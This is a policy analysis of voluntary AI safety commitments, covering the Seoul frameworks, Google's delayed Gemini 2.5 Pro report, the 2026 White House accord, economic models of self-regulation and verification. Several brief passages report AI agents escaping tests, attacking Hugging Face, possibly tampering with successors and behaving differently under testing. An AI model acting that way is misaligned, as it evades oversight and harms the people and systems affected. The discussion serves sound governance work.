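It is easier to check whether a company has published the framework it promised at Seoul than to judge how far that framework limits what the company does. In its *AI Safety Index* of summer 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation with strong views about AI, graded seven developers on their safety work in general. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI received a C, and xAI and Meta each received a D, although all four had published frameworks. The institute chose the panel that decided the grades, so the grades are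 open to dispute, but they suggest that companies whose frameworks have similar headings can take very different amounts of care.

Companies also set their own thresholds, so the promise not to deploy an intolerably risky model is only as strict as each company makes it. In its revised policy of February 2026, Anthropic does not promise to delay a dangerous model if a close rival lacks strong safeguards. The Seoul text contains no such exception. Anthropic could reply that the text lets each company decide which risks are intolerable, and that a model adds little risk if others have already released something just as dangerous. This may be a fair reading of the text. But a government that thought in 2024 it had obtained a promise to stop would now find that the promise depends on how other companies behave.

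### Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-known dispute about the Seoul commitments is over when Google published its safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google released the model, then its most capable, on 25 March 2025 without a report on its safety tests. The following week, a Google manager told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that the company had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. Google published a short report on 16 April, 22 days after the release, and a fuller one on 28 April.

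In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises. They objected to the delay and to the fuller report not naming the outside testers it mentioned. In Seoul, the companies had promised to be open about how they assessed risks and about any part outsiders, including governments, played.

Google replied in Time magazine that it was keeping its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that its models went through rigorous checks, including by AISI. It also named three other outside testers. But it acknowledged that AISI had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its public release.

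Google can reasonably argue that it kept to the letter of the commitments. The Seoul text requires openness, but it doesn't require a company to publish its results on the day it releases a model. The companies also didn't promise in Seoul to let AISI test every model in advance. If Google tested the model itself before 25 March, as it says it did, it did the part that protects the public most directly.

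The label "experimental" is a less convincing defense. A model that can help someone attack a computer network is equally dangerous whatever its maker calls it, and the public could already use this one. If the label postpones the duty to report, the developer can decide when that duty begins. A report published a month late also cannot help anyone who wants to object before people start using the model. Google's promise was unclear, so the company probably did not clearly break it, but it did defeat much of the promise's purpose.

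The dispute also shows that public complaints can get a developer to disclose useful information. Five months after the release, the letter and the press coverage led Google to disclose who had tested the model and when.

### The accord of September 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 followed a summer in which AI agents repeatedly escaped from tests. President Trump signed it with the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign the accord.

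The text takes up a single page and describes four "layers of controls and audits", which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The text mentions cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
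3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

Each layer checks the ones before it, so a later layer might catch a weak control that the engineers overlook. Banks and listed companies have similar arrangements. But the layers concern how a company supervises itself. The signatories did not agree on any level of risk at which a company must hold back a model, or mention the slower development that Amodei had called for two weeks earlier.

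Connor Martin, a former official who negotiated binding security agreements between the US government and companies, analysed the accord's wording in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The signatories wrote that they "believe" each company "should" implement the four layers. Martin says any government lawyer would strike out both words, because nobody could show that a company had broken such a promise. He found the firmer "will" only where the companies agree to meet regularly to discuss standards. The law required the agreements he negotiated to be effective, verifiable and enforceable, and he thinks the accord leaves it to others to meet those requirements.

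Martin may slightly understate what the companies agreed to. Near the end of the text, in a passage that Republic World also quotes, they call the controls and audits critical and say each of them is "committed to doing this". On Hawley's account of trust, that is enough for a commitment, so a company that never hired an auditor could not claim it had only expressed an opinion. Martin's criticism still holds for the details, because the companies committed to "robust" controls but the text gives outsiders no way to judge whether a control is robust.

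Trump called the AI accord "morally binding". It sets no penalties, assigns no agency to supervise compliance and names no auditors, according to the National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, objects in Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* that the accord lets AI firms define safety on their own terms.

The accord's layer on outside scrutiny refers only to a partnership with an auditor or evaluator, which could mean a visit once a year. Some accounts make the accord sound stronger than it is. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, writes that the companies committed to embedding outside experts in their development process, with the power to raise the alarm. Amodei and Sam Altman had promised embedded evaluators earlier in September, but only for Anthropic and OpenAI.

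On 3 December the administration met the six companies and announced deadlines, according to a White House statement reported by CNA. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a process for putting internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls. They also "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then to review their compliance.

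The dates in the accord are an improvement, because a company without an auditor on 1 January will clearly be late. But a company could keep most of the promises while changing very little about how it works. It could announce a process before it had any new controls, and set minimum standards as low as it liked. The promise about the board committee is the weakest, because a company whose committee didn't meet could say that it had aimed to. As of early December 2026, neither date has passed, so it is too early to say whether the companies have kept the accord.

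### Five ways a promise fails

The three sets of promises have failed, or could fail, in five main ways, and each leaves a regulator with a different complaint.

**Vague terms.** In 2023 the companies promised rewards for outsiders who found flaws. A year later, the programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards, and OpenAI's excluded all problems with its models. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, said the wording was so vague that even such a programme arguably complied. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks on this commitment at the end of 2024. OpenAI may have changed its programme by then, or two informed assessors may have read the same wording differently.

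The promise to test models before release was vague about how much testing was enough. According to Transformer, OpenAI rushed through its internal tests of GPT-4o in a week, and an insider said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the launch was safe. Because OpenAI had done some testing, it could still say it had kept its promise.

Companies have no duty to report whether they have kept their commitments, even clear ones. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, an American digital rights group, told the publication Transformer that even where companies said they had red-teamed their models thoroughly, outsiders did not know what they had tested or found. Some companies did publish updates on their commitments, but they judged themselves generously. Meta, for instance, claimed to have shared information about risks because it had published documents about its models. Wang and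 colleagues gave no credit for this because they counted only information that went beyond what was already public.

One proposal is that companies report what they have done about each commitment six months after signing. This would take a developer very little work. Anthropic already keeps a public page listing what it has done about each of its commitments, though the page gives only Anthropic's own view of its record.

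The Seoul text sets no deadline for publishing reports, so Google could publish its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro a month after the release without breaching it. The accord also had no deadlines for its first two months, until the White House set dates in December. Without those dates, a company that had no auditor in 2028 could have said it was still looking for a suitable one.

Sometimes a company means to keep a promise, but its reasons for doing so change or another obligation gets in the way. After Trump won the presidential election in November 2024, FedScoop asked all 16 signatories of the 2023 commitments whether they would stick to them. *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* reports that only some explicitly said they would. Inflection said its commitments remained, while Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. The companies had made their promises to an administration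 that was about to leave office, and it was no longer obvious who would complain if a company dropped them. Still, declining to comment on politics a few weeks after an election doesn't mean a company is refusing to keep its promise.

The White House's request that OpenAI and Anthropic withhold models from British testers is a more direct example, because it conflicted with the companies' promises to the British government. A regulator can do little about such changes in advance except ask for notice.

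A **plain breach** requires a clear promise, a date or event by which the company had to keep it, and evidence that it did not. The Seoul signatories that published no framework by February 2025 meet this test, as does xAI, which missed its own deadline that May. Self-replication is a less certain case. The 2023 White House commitments specifically mention testing for a model's ability to copy itself, and Microsoft and Meta did not appear to do this. Meta told Transformer that it did test for autonomous cyber abilities, which could be a precursor to self-replication.

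The list of plain breaches is short, but few of the companies' promises were clear enough to breach. The Seoul deadline was the most precise promise in the first two sets, and more than a third of the original signatories appear to have missed it. Most of the companies that missed it were not at the frontier, so their lapses matter less than one by OpenAI or Google would have. Even so, a lack of proven breaches should reassure a regulator only if the regulator could have proved one.

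### The case for voluntary promises

Defenders of these commitments argue that they are quicker than legislation. Seven companies signed in July 2023, but the EU's AI Office could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August 2026. A government that waited for a law would have had nothing from the companies during those three years.

Voluntary commitments are also easier to revise. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomes the 2026 accord because it lets government and industry adapt as the technology changes, and because companies may choose their auditors without the government having to license any. Cato also raises the possibility that federal agencies could punish companies that break a public promise. Vague commitments are hard to score, but the vagueness can be useful, since nobody in 2023 could have written a good test for the agents of 2026. But the need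 for flexibility alone doesn't explain why the companies could not have promised to report what they had done, or set a deadline for reporting it.

Voluntary commitments can also lead to binding rules. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI built on the commitments made that July. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish the kind of safety framework that the Seoul signatories had promised. By the time California's legislators acted, they could read a dozen existing frameworks to see what such a rule would require of a company. The accord's signatories acknowledge that it may make sense to turn their four layers into law "over time".

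Expected laws can also shape voluntary commitments. California passed a law on audit standards in September 2026, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*, and several state and federal draft laws already included outside audits. Some of what the companies promised at the White House may have been what they already expected the law to require.

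Voluntary commitments can outlast binding rules. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on taking office, but nobody formally cancelled the 2023 commitments. This is a small advantage, because leaving an unenforced promise in place burdens no one. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the commitments, told Sanger that the Biden administration had known voluntary pledges would not be enough and so followed them with the order.

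The Cato Institute also has doubts about the accord, because a new company that never signed it would be free to ignore it. The accord also doesn't define what the government may do to a signatory that doesn't comply, so the company can't tell whether to expect a lawsuit, an export control or nothing. Cato worries that this gives the executive branch too much power over companies. It also makes the accord less useful to a regulator, since undefined penalties can't easily deter companies.

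### Whether the companies would have done it anyway

Even a perfect record would not prove that the commitments changed what companies did. All 16 companies in the White House study reported what their models could do, but a company that wants customers will advertise its product's abilities with or without a pledge. Wang and colleagues also looked for evidence dating back to the beginning of 2023, about six months before the first companies signed, so companies may have earned some points for things they were already doing.

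The companies that signed first, in July 2023, scored highest, averaging 69% against 45% for the September group. Both groups had at least 15 months before the scoring, so the extra time probably explains little of the difference. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business was closer to what the commitments required. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. The members may have learned from each other, but they also included the developers most likely to build dangerous models, which had more reason to work on safety with or without a pledge.

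A better test would compare companies that signed with similar ones that did not. Suppose the share of signatories that let outsiders attack their models before release rose from 30% to 70% in two years, while the share among similar non-signatories rose from 20% to 55%. The pledge could then explain about 5 percentage points of the signatories' 40-point rise. Nobody has made this comparison, and it would be difficult because almost every leading American developer signed. The *AI Safety Index* offers very weak evidence. It gave an F to both Zhipu AI, which had signed in Seoul, and DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, which had not.

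The best evidence that a promise changed what companies did comes from the Seoul deadline, which was the Paris summit. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their frameworks within about ten days of the summit. A company publishing for its own reasons would have had no particular reason to choose those days. Some of the three might have published a framework eventually, but the promise at least made them do it sooner. The promise affected when they published a document, but the dates cannot show whether any of them went on to treat a model differently.

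This fits the rest of the record fairly well. Developers have tended to keep promises to write something, join something or set something up, particularly by a public deadline. Most of what the accord's signatories must do by the end of January is of this kind, so they will probably do it. AISI relies on developers to delay a profitable model after a bad test, which is harder. There is no public case yet of a company doing this because of a promise it made to a government in any of the three sets.

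Before signing the accord, Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to let in outside evaluators, so if either company has an auditor at the first deadline on 31 December, that would be weak evidence that the accord had any effect. If Nvidia or xAI hired one in the last week of the year, that would be stronger evidence.

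## Self-regulation and the threat of law

A developer that breaks a voluntary promise may face no immediate penalty, but it may also make a binding law more likely. Economists call the prospect of such a law a background threat. A regulator without sanctions can benefit from this threat as long as someone else can legislate.

### What a threat can buy

Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled a polluter that can either agree to clean up or risk a law being passed. The polluter will accept an agreement that costs up to the expected cost of the law, which is the law's cost to the polluter multiplied by the probability that it passes. By the same reasoning, if a law would cost a developer £100 million and has a 25% chance of passing, the developer will spend up to £25 million to avoid it.

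How much safety the threat of law produces depends on how quickly costs rise. Suppose q units of safety work cost a developer q² million pounds and each unit is worth £20 million to the public. The best amount for society is then 10 units, which cost £100 million, and a law would require that amount. *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) adds that the regulator also compares an agreement with its chances of getting a law through the legislature. The grid shows the range of agreements both sides could accept, leaving out the effort of getting a law passed.

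| Chance of a law | Most the developer will spend | Most safety work it will accept | Least the regulator will accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64% | £64 million | 8 units | 4 units |
| 25% | £25 million | 5 units | 1.3 units |
| 4% | £4 million | 2 units | 0.2 units |
| 1% | £1 million | 1 unit | 0.05 units |
| 0% | nothing | none | none |

Even a 4% chance of a law can lead companies to do a fifth of the work, because the first steps are easy. In AI, the easy steps include publishing a framework or appointing a committee, while holding back a finished model is among the hardest. A weak threat would therefore produce roughly the record that developers have, with many documents and no known case of a company delaying a model because it had promised a government it would.

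As the threat of law fades, the regulator will also accept a weaker agreement, because it has less to gain by waiting. Bargaining power determines which of the mutually acceptable agreements the two sides reach, and a regulator that badly needs an agreement will probably get one of the weakest.

The threat works only if the chance of a law depends on how the developer behaves. Suppose a law would cost the developer £100 million, and good behaviour reduces the chance of it passing from 25% to 20%. Good behaviour is then worth £5 million to the developer, rather than the £25 million the law was expected to cost it. In the model, the regulator stops seeking a law once the firm agrees, but AISI cannot promise that Parliament will do the same.

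Companies can also weaken the threat of a law by doing a little before the regulator asks. In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, the regulator decides how hard to push for a law, and pushes less when there is less to gain from one. Suppose, in the example above, that raising the probability of a law to p takes effort that costs the regulator £100p² million. If the developer has done nothing, the regulator pushes until the probability is 50%, and the developer would agree to up to 7.1 units. If the developer has already done two units, the regulator pushes only to 32%, and the developer would agree to at most 5.9. Fleckinger and Glachant conclude that such early efforts leave society worse off when a voluntary agreement follows, but better off when the regulator can only legislate. Developers that lent AISI their models may have weakened the case for giving it a legal right to them, whether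 or not they meant to.

### A threat aimed at a whole industry

A law usually applies to every company in an industry, so each would like the others to do the work of preventing it. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, give an example with two identical firms that each emit 10 units of pollution. The regulator wants total emissions of 16 units and will tax both firms if they miss the target. If both cooperate, they earn $96 each. If only one does, it makes the whole cut and earns $84, while the other earns $100. If neither does, both pay the tax and earn $64 each.

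A firm that expects the other to cooperate will therefore leave the work to it. A firm that expects no help will still do the work itself, because it earns $84 by doing so and only $64 if neither firm does. The firms meet the target, though one free-rides. With a stricter target of 12, the lone cooperator would earn $36, the same as under the tax, so the arrangement could collapse.

The threat of law is a weaker reason for self-regulation in AI than in pollution. One factory can compensate for another by cutting its own emissions twice as much, but a careful developer cannot make a rival's unsafe model safe by taking twice as much care with its own. If a developer expects a careless rival to cause the disaster that leads to a law, the threat gives it little reason to be careful, because its own restraint will not prevent the law.

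### The chemical industry's programme

American chemical companies started a programme called Responsible Care in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Their trade association, which had long worked to protect its members from government regulation, made the programme a condition of membership. It had six codes with more than 100 management practices, but companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the late 1990s the association had not expelled any member for falling short.

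*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with non-members, using data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. American law required plants to report their toxic emissions. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level predicted from its size and type of production.

Companies with dirtier plants than their peers were more likely to be members of the programme. Members also reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. This difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, a method that relies only on data from the few companies that joined or left during the period. They therefore advised caution about saying that the programme did harm, but they found no evidence that it helped.

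The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half in those years. A member could therefore have truthfully advertised a large improvement that the programme did nothing to cause. AI developers' progress reports on their voluntary commitments have the same weakness.

Later estimates, which follow plants up to 2001, show a worse record on pollution but a better one on accidents. Members' plants polluted about 16% more than comparable plants, but had between 0.7 and 3 fewer accidents a year per 100 plants, depending on the method. One plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its workers, while steady emissions mostly harm other people. Similarly, self-regulation by AI developers may work better against the theft of their models than against the misuse of models they release.

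From 2005, members had to have an outside body certify that they were following the programme. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no statistically significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. Certification may have had a small effect that these studies missed, but the results are a reason for caution about the White House accord, which also relies on outside auditors.

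In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, from the Tuck School of Business, King writes that effective programmes use pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation to discipline their members, and also need impartial evaluation. On this view, certification gave Responsible Care the evaluation but not the outside pressure.

### Signing and following through

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied which companies keep their promises. They followed American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some of these plants had committed to policing their own compliance. They were more likely to follow through if regulators heavily inspected them and their competitors, or if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with poor compliance records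 were less likely to follow through.

These findings are compatible because a threat and an inspection affect different decisions. An explicit threat gives a company a reason to sign, even if it does not intend to change much, while inspections give it a reason to act after signing. Plants that volunteered without a threat may also have been more willing to comply from the start, so the study cannot show that removing the threat made them behave better. For AI, the study suggests that a regulator should expect less from promises that companies made while several authorities were investigating them, unless somebody inspects the companies afterwards.

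Threats aimed at particular companies can change their conduct directly. In 1999, the US Environmental Protection Agency sued the owners of 46 power plants for breaking emissions rules that applied to older plants after major modifications. *Averting Regulatory Enforcement* (Keohane, Mansur and Voynov, 2007) used plants' past emissions and investments to estimate how likely the agency was to sue over each one. Just before the lawsuits, emissions fell by about 10% at plants whose probability was one standard deviation higher. These companies feared enforcement of an existing law, and none could rely on a competitor to prevent the lawsuit.

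### The nuclear operators

The best-known success of self-regulation is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American nuclear operators founded in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams inspect and grade plants, and chief executives learn how their plants compare. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. He thought INPO had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. INPO's share of the credit is hard to determine because the government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island.

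INPO had advantages that Responsible Care lacked. King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, note that INPO dealt with fewer companies and that government regulation limited economic competition between them. Rees also described the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice gave the NRC its assessment of a plant, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. INPO could rely mostly on embarrassment because operators knew the NRC might step in if embarrassment failed.

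Insurers helped too, since the industry's mutual insurer considers INPO's ratings when setting premiums. But their influence had limits. Thomas (2026) notes in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that the pool of private nuclear insurers offers policies of only $500 million, less than the insurance on a single commercial aircraft. He adds that the industry created INPO after regulation and insurance had both failed to prevent Three Mile Island.

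The grid compares the nuclear operators with frontier AI developers.

| Feature | Nuclear operators | Frontier developers in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of companies | Small | Smaller still, but developers of open-weight models can stay outside any scheme |
| Competition | Limited by regulation | Intense |
| Inspection | INPO teams visit and grade plants | Only Anthropic and OpenAI have promised evaluators who work inside the company |
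| Regulator behind the scheme | Can shut down a plant | Can withdraw a model in the EU, but no British regulator can |
| Insurers | Use INPO's ratings | Lack reliable data on the risks |

Competition is probably the hardest difference to overcome. A utility that spent more on safety could often recover the money from its customers, who had no other supplier. An AI developer that spends an extra three months on safety may lose customers to a rival.

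Thomas proposes copying the American financial industry instead. Brokers must belong to a self-regulatory body called FINRA, which can fine or ban them, and the federal Securities and Exchange Commission approves FINRA's rules. All the leading AI developers except xAI already belong to the Frontier Model Forum, but membership is voluntary and the forum has no legal authority. Thomas would have Congress make membership compulsory and let the forum suspend dangerous models under a new agency's supervision. This would stop rivals from undercutting a careful company, and an exemption from competition law would let them agree on safety standards. But the proposal requires Congress to pass a law, so it cannot help a regulator when no such law is coming.

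### How likely a law is

In the United States, the threat of federal law is weak. Just Security reported in the spring of 2026 that the administration's policy framework was meant to discourage Congress from overseeing frontier development and to override state laws on the subject. The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act had stalled in committee amid partisan disputes, disagreement about overriding state laws, and fear of losing the race with China. After the breaches of that summer, the White House obtained a voluntary accord. On legislation, the accord says only that its measures may eventually become law.

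By contrast, Thomas reports that 80% of American adults want the government to regulate AI safety even if this slows progress. But voters can hold that view and still choose candidates for other reasons, so it may take another serious incident to turn their opinion into legislation.

The states are a more credible threat because two of them have already legislated, but the law a state passes can be weaker than the one first proposed. California's SB 1047 would have required safety evaluations and a way to shut models down, and would have let the attorney general sue over catastrophic harm. The governor vetoed it, and the state later adopted the weaker SB 53. A developer deciding how much to spend on avoiding a law will consider the law likely to pass, which may cost it much less than the one campaigners want.

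A federal law could even save developers money if it overrode state laws. A developer that spends £40 million a year on complying with state laws would save £15 million a year if a federal law that cost it £25 million a year replaced them. Such a law would be no threat to the developer, however likely it was to pass.

In Britain, the threat comes mainly from parliamentary committees, which have detailed the gaps in the law. Ministers still prefer to regulate AI where people use it, and in November the prime minister asked the laboratories for transparency. A British government with a majority can usually pass the bills it wants, so the threat could grow quickly if ministers changed their minds. But a developer can leave the country, so a law cannot cost it more than it would lose by leaving. A developer that makes £300 million of profit a year from British sales will not spend £400 million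 a year to avoid a British law.

The EU's threat is the most credible of the three because the EU already has its law, so developers there fear enforcement, as the power plant owners did. The Commission has also requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic by name, so neither can leave the problem to its competitors. The threat is strongest for clear duties, such as handing over documents, and weaker for the AI Act's vague duty to reduce risks.

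An incident can change the odds of legislation within months. Australia, for example, made plans for a new AI safety regulator after the Medicare breach. But OpenAI was not expected to face consequences for that breach, and the new rules would apply to its competitors too. Developers may conclude that even when a threatened law is passed, the company that provoked it bears only part of the burden.

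### When companies ask for rules

OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for binding regulation, which is unusual for companies threatened with it. The newsletter AI Central argues that leading developers want rules that only they can afford to follow. It says that if the four layers of control in the White House accord became law, the signatories would have written the rules and would already be complying with them, while smaller companies and developers of open-weight models would have to build the same arrangements from scratch. Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has likewise described the companies' safety campaign as a moat against competitors.

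AI Central goes too far in saying that every signatory already operated all four layers, since the White House later had to set deadlines for them. But the charge of favouring large companies doesn't depend on that claim, because a rule can favour companies that have not yet complied with it.

Thomas replies that compliance is no real barrier when a frontier model already costs billions of dollars in computing power. His argument is persuasive for companies that compete at the frontier. If compliance cost £50 million a year, it would add 1% to the budget of a developer spending £5 billion, but 50% if the developer spent £100 million. Legislators could exempt the smaller company, and Thomas suggests thresholds based on computing power, revenue and research spending. His argument is less persuasive for open-weight developers, whatever their size. They could not obey a rule requiring them to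 withdraw a dangerous model, because anyone could have kept a copy. That may be a good reason to restrict the release of some open models, but the restriction would also remove competitors.

A company can ask for a rule out of self-interest and still be right that the public needs it. Legislators can test the charge of self-interest by looking at what the companies want the rule to contain. A developer that mainly wanted protection from competitors would favour expensive paperwork for everyone, while one that wanted safety should also accept a regulator's power to stop its releases. Officials who believe the charge will be less willing to support a law, which weakens the threat of legislation.

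### When a weak rule makes products less safe

Companies may also want a law because it lets them do what they could not trust each other to do voluntarily. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* shows how, using a game between a general developer and a specialist that adapts its model. In the simplest version, the developer brings the model to some level of safety, the specialist can raise that level, and customers pay more for a safer product.

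Suppose revenue is 4 times the final level of safety, the two companies split that revenue equally, and each pays the square of the safety it adds. Without a rule, each adds 1 unit, because a second unit would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The grid shows what happens under different rules.

| Legal minimum | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer earns | Specialist earns |
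|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Specialist must reach 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| Developer must reach 2, specialist 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In the second row, the developer stops working on safety because the law makes the specialist do it. The specialist barely breaks even, and the product becomes less safe than it was without a rule. With these numbers, a minimum for the specialist alone changes nothing if it is below 1.5, reduces safety if it is between 1.5 and 2, and increases safety if it is somewhat above 2. A rule can therefore reduce safety when it requires slightly less than the industry was already doing.

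In the last row, rules for both companies double the safety of the product and leave each of them better off. They could not achieve this with an informal promise. If the developer contributed its 2 units, the specialist would earn more by adding only 1, and the developer would earn 2 instead of its original 3. The law works as a commitment device because it prevents either company from doing less than its share.

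The backfiring result holds in a wide range of cases, provided that, without a rule, the developer would have invested something in safety and the specialist would have made a profit. In one of the paper's numerical examples with three specialists, a rule for specialists alone made two of the three products less safe, while a rule for the developer alone made all three slightly safer.

This is a direct problem for Britain's policy of regulating AI at the point of use. A hospital regulator that sets a modest standard for medical software might give an AI developer a reason to leave safety to the software company. However, the model assumes that customers pay for safety, and they may pay nothing to protect strangers from a cyberattack. A developer that was already doing little to protect strangers could not cut back much in response to a weak rule, but it would also gain less from a strong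 one.

### Relying on another country's law

Foreign law might support AISI even if British law does not. Responsible Care offers a possible parallel. Holtmaat, Adolph and Prakash (2019) argue in *The Global Diffusion of Environmental Clubs* that pressure from importing countries supports the programme abroad. An exporter may join to satisfy foreign customers even if its own government does not ask it to. But the American evidence shows that firms can join without polluting less.

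A strict foreign law protects Britain best when a safeguard costs the same however many countries benefit from it. If better protection against theft costs a developer £30 million and European sales are worth £500 million, the developer will pay for it, and the same protection covers the model it sells in Britain. But if a filter blocks some legitimate security work and so costs the developer £40 million of sales in each market, the developer has a reason to install it in Europe and leave it out in Britain.

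Foreign law can also make a promise to AISI easier to enforce. California requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, so AISI could ask a developer to include in that framework its promise of early access, or of a delay after a bad test. If the developer broke the promise, British officials could take their evidence to California's attorney general. But the attorney general would have to agree that the law covered the promise, and the fine would be small. Anthropic keeps its own policy separate from its compliance documents, and other developers could do the same. If a developer refused to move a promise from its own policy to its compliance documents, AISI would at least learn how firmly the developer meant to keep it.

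## Verification in place of trust

Verification means that someone other than the promiser checks whether a promise has been kept. In the condition for keeping a promise, it raises q, the chance of discovering a breach, but does not increase L, the loss that follows if someone acts on the discovery.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that extra inspections can achieve little by themselves. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan persuaded the state's pollution regulator to inspect one group of factories about twice as often as usual. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), they report that these factories complied only slightly better than the others. They attribute this mainly to poor targeting. The regulator kept its severe penalties mostly for extreme polluters, and the extra inspections, which were random, found fewer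 of these than the visits officials chose themselves.

A regulator that cannot punish developers can still use what it learns, as ministers did when they warned businesses about the first Mythos model. It can also give customers, courts and foreign regulators the evidence they need to act.

### Monitoring and trust

The economist Partha Dasgupta, in *Trust as a Commodity* (1988), treated trust as something people need when they must act before they can monitor what others do. On this view, a regulator that could monitor everything before it had to act would not need trust. Baier thought that trusting someone means giving them discretion, and she compared trust to a fragile plant that may not survive having its roots inspected, even if they are healthy. A regulator that wants both to check developers and to trust them therefore seems to want incompatible things.

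The conflict is less serious if trust always concerns a particular matter. A restaurant owner who counts the till every night does not trust his manager with it. But if the money is right every night for a year, he may reasonably let her choose the suppliers without checking her choices. The counts are some evidence of her honesty, unless she was honest only because she knew he would count.

AISI can partly deal with that proviso by choosing its checks at random. Suppose a developer makes 200 factual claims in a safety report and AISI checks 20 of them. If 20 of the 200 were false, a random check would miss all of them only about 11% of the time, so a clean result is fairly good evidence about the other 180. If the developer chose which 20 AISI could check, a clean result would show almost nothing about the rest.

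AISI cannot verify a promise to delay a release by checking a sample of the developer's claims, because it can see whether the developer keeps the promise only when the model is ready and money is at stake. This is the situation Dasgupta describes, in which one has to act before one can monitor.

Verification by a third party also requires trust in that party. If a non-profit examines a developer and reports that its safeguards work, AISI has to take the non-profit's word instead of the developer's.

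### What each kind of check can reveal

Pre-deployment testing shows some of what a finished model can do. If AISI's scientists get a model to break into a practice network, it has that ability, whatever its maker believes. If they fail, they learn less, because the model might have succeeded with better instructions or more computing power.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists three things that a test just before release can miss. A model can do damage inside the company long before then, for instance by tampering with its successor. Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, was trying to become an embedded evaluator when it published the paper, so it had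 an interest in the conclusion. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during development, and no test of a finished model could have caught that.

Disclosed documents show what a company claims to do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out its safety procedures to meet Californian and European requirements, and regulators there can hold the company to those procedures. But such documents contain only the facts that the company selected.

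Two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report illustrate the difference more access can make. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". METR also had extensive internal data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also said that the public report understated how much Anthropic's research was speeding up. The reviews covered different subjects, so access may not explain the whole difference,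 but METR could not have reached its conclusion about the public report from that report alone.

**Incident reports** cover what went wrong only if the company noticed it and decided that it counted as an incident. American pilots have a good reason to report their own mistakes, because the aviation regulator waives its penalties for most unintentional violations that pilots report to a confidential system run by NASA. AISI cannot offer developers the same bargain because it has no penalties to waive.

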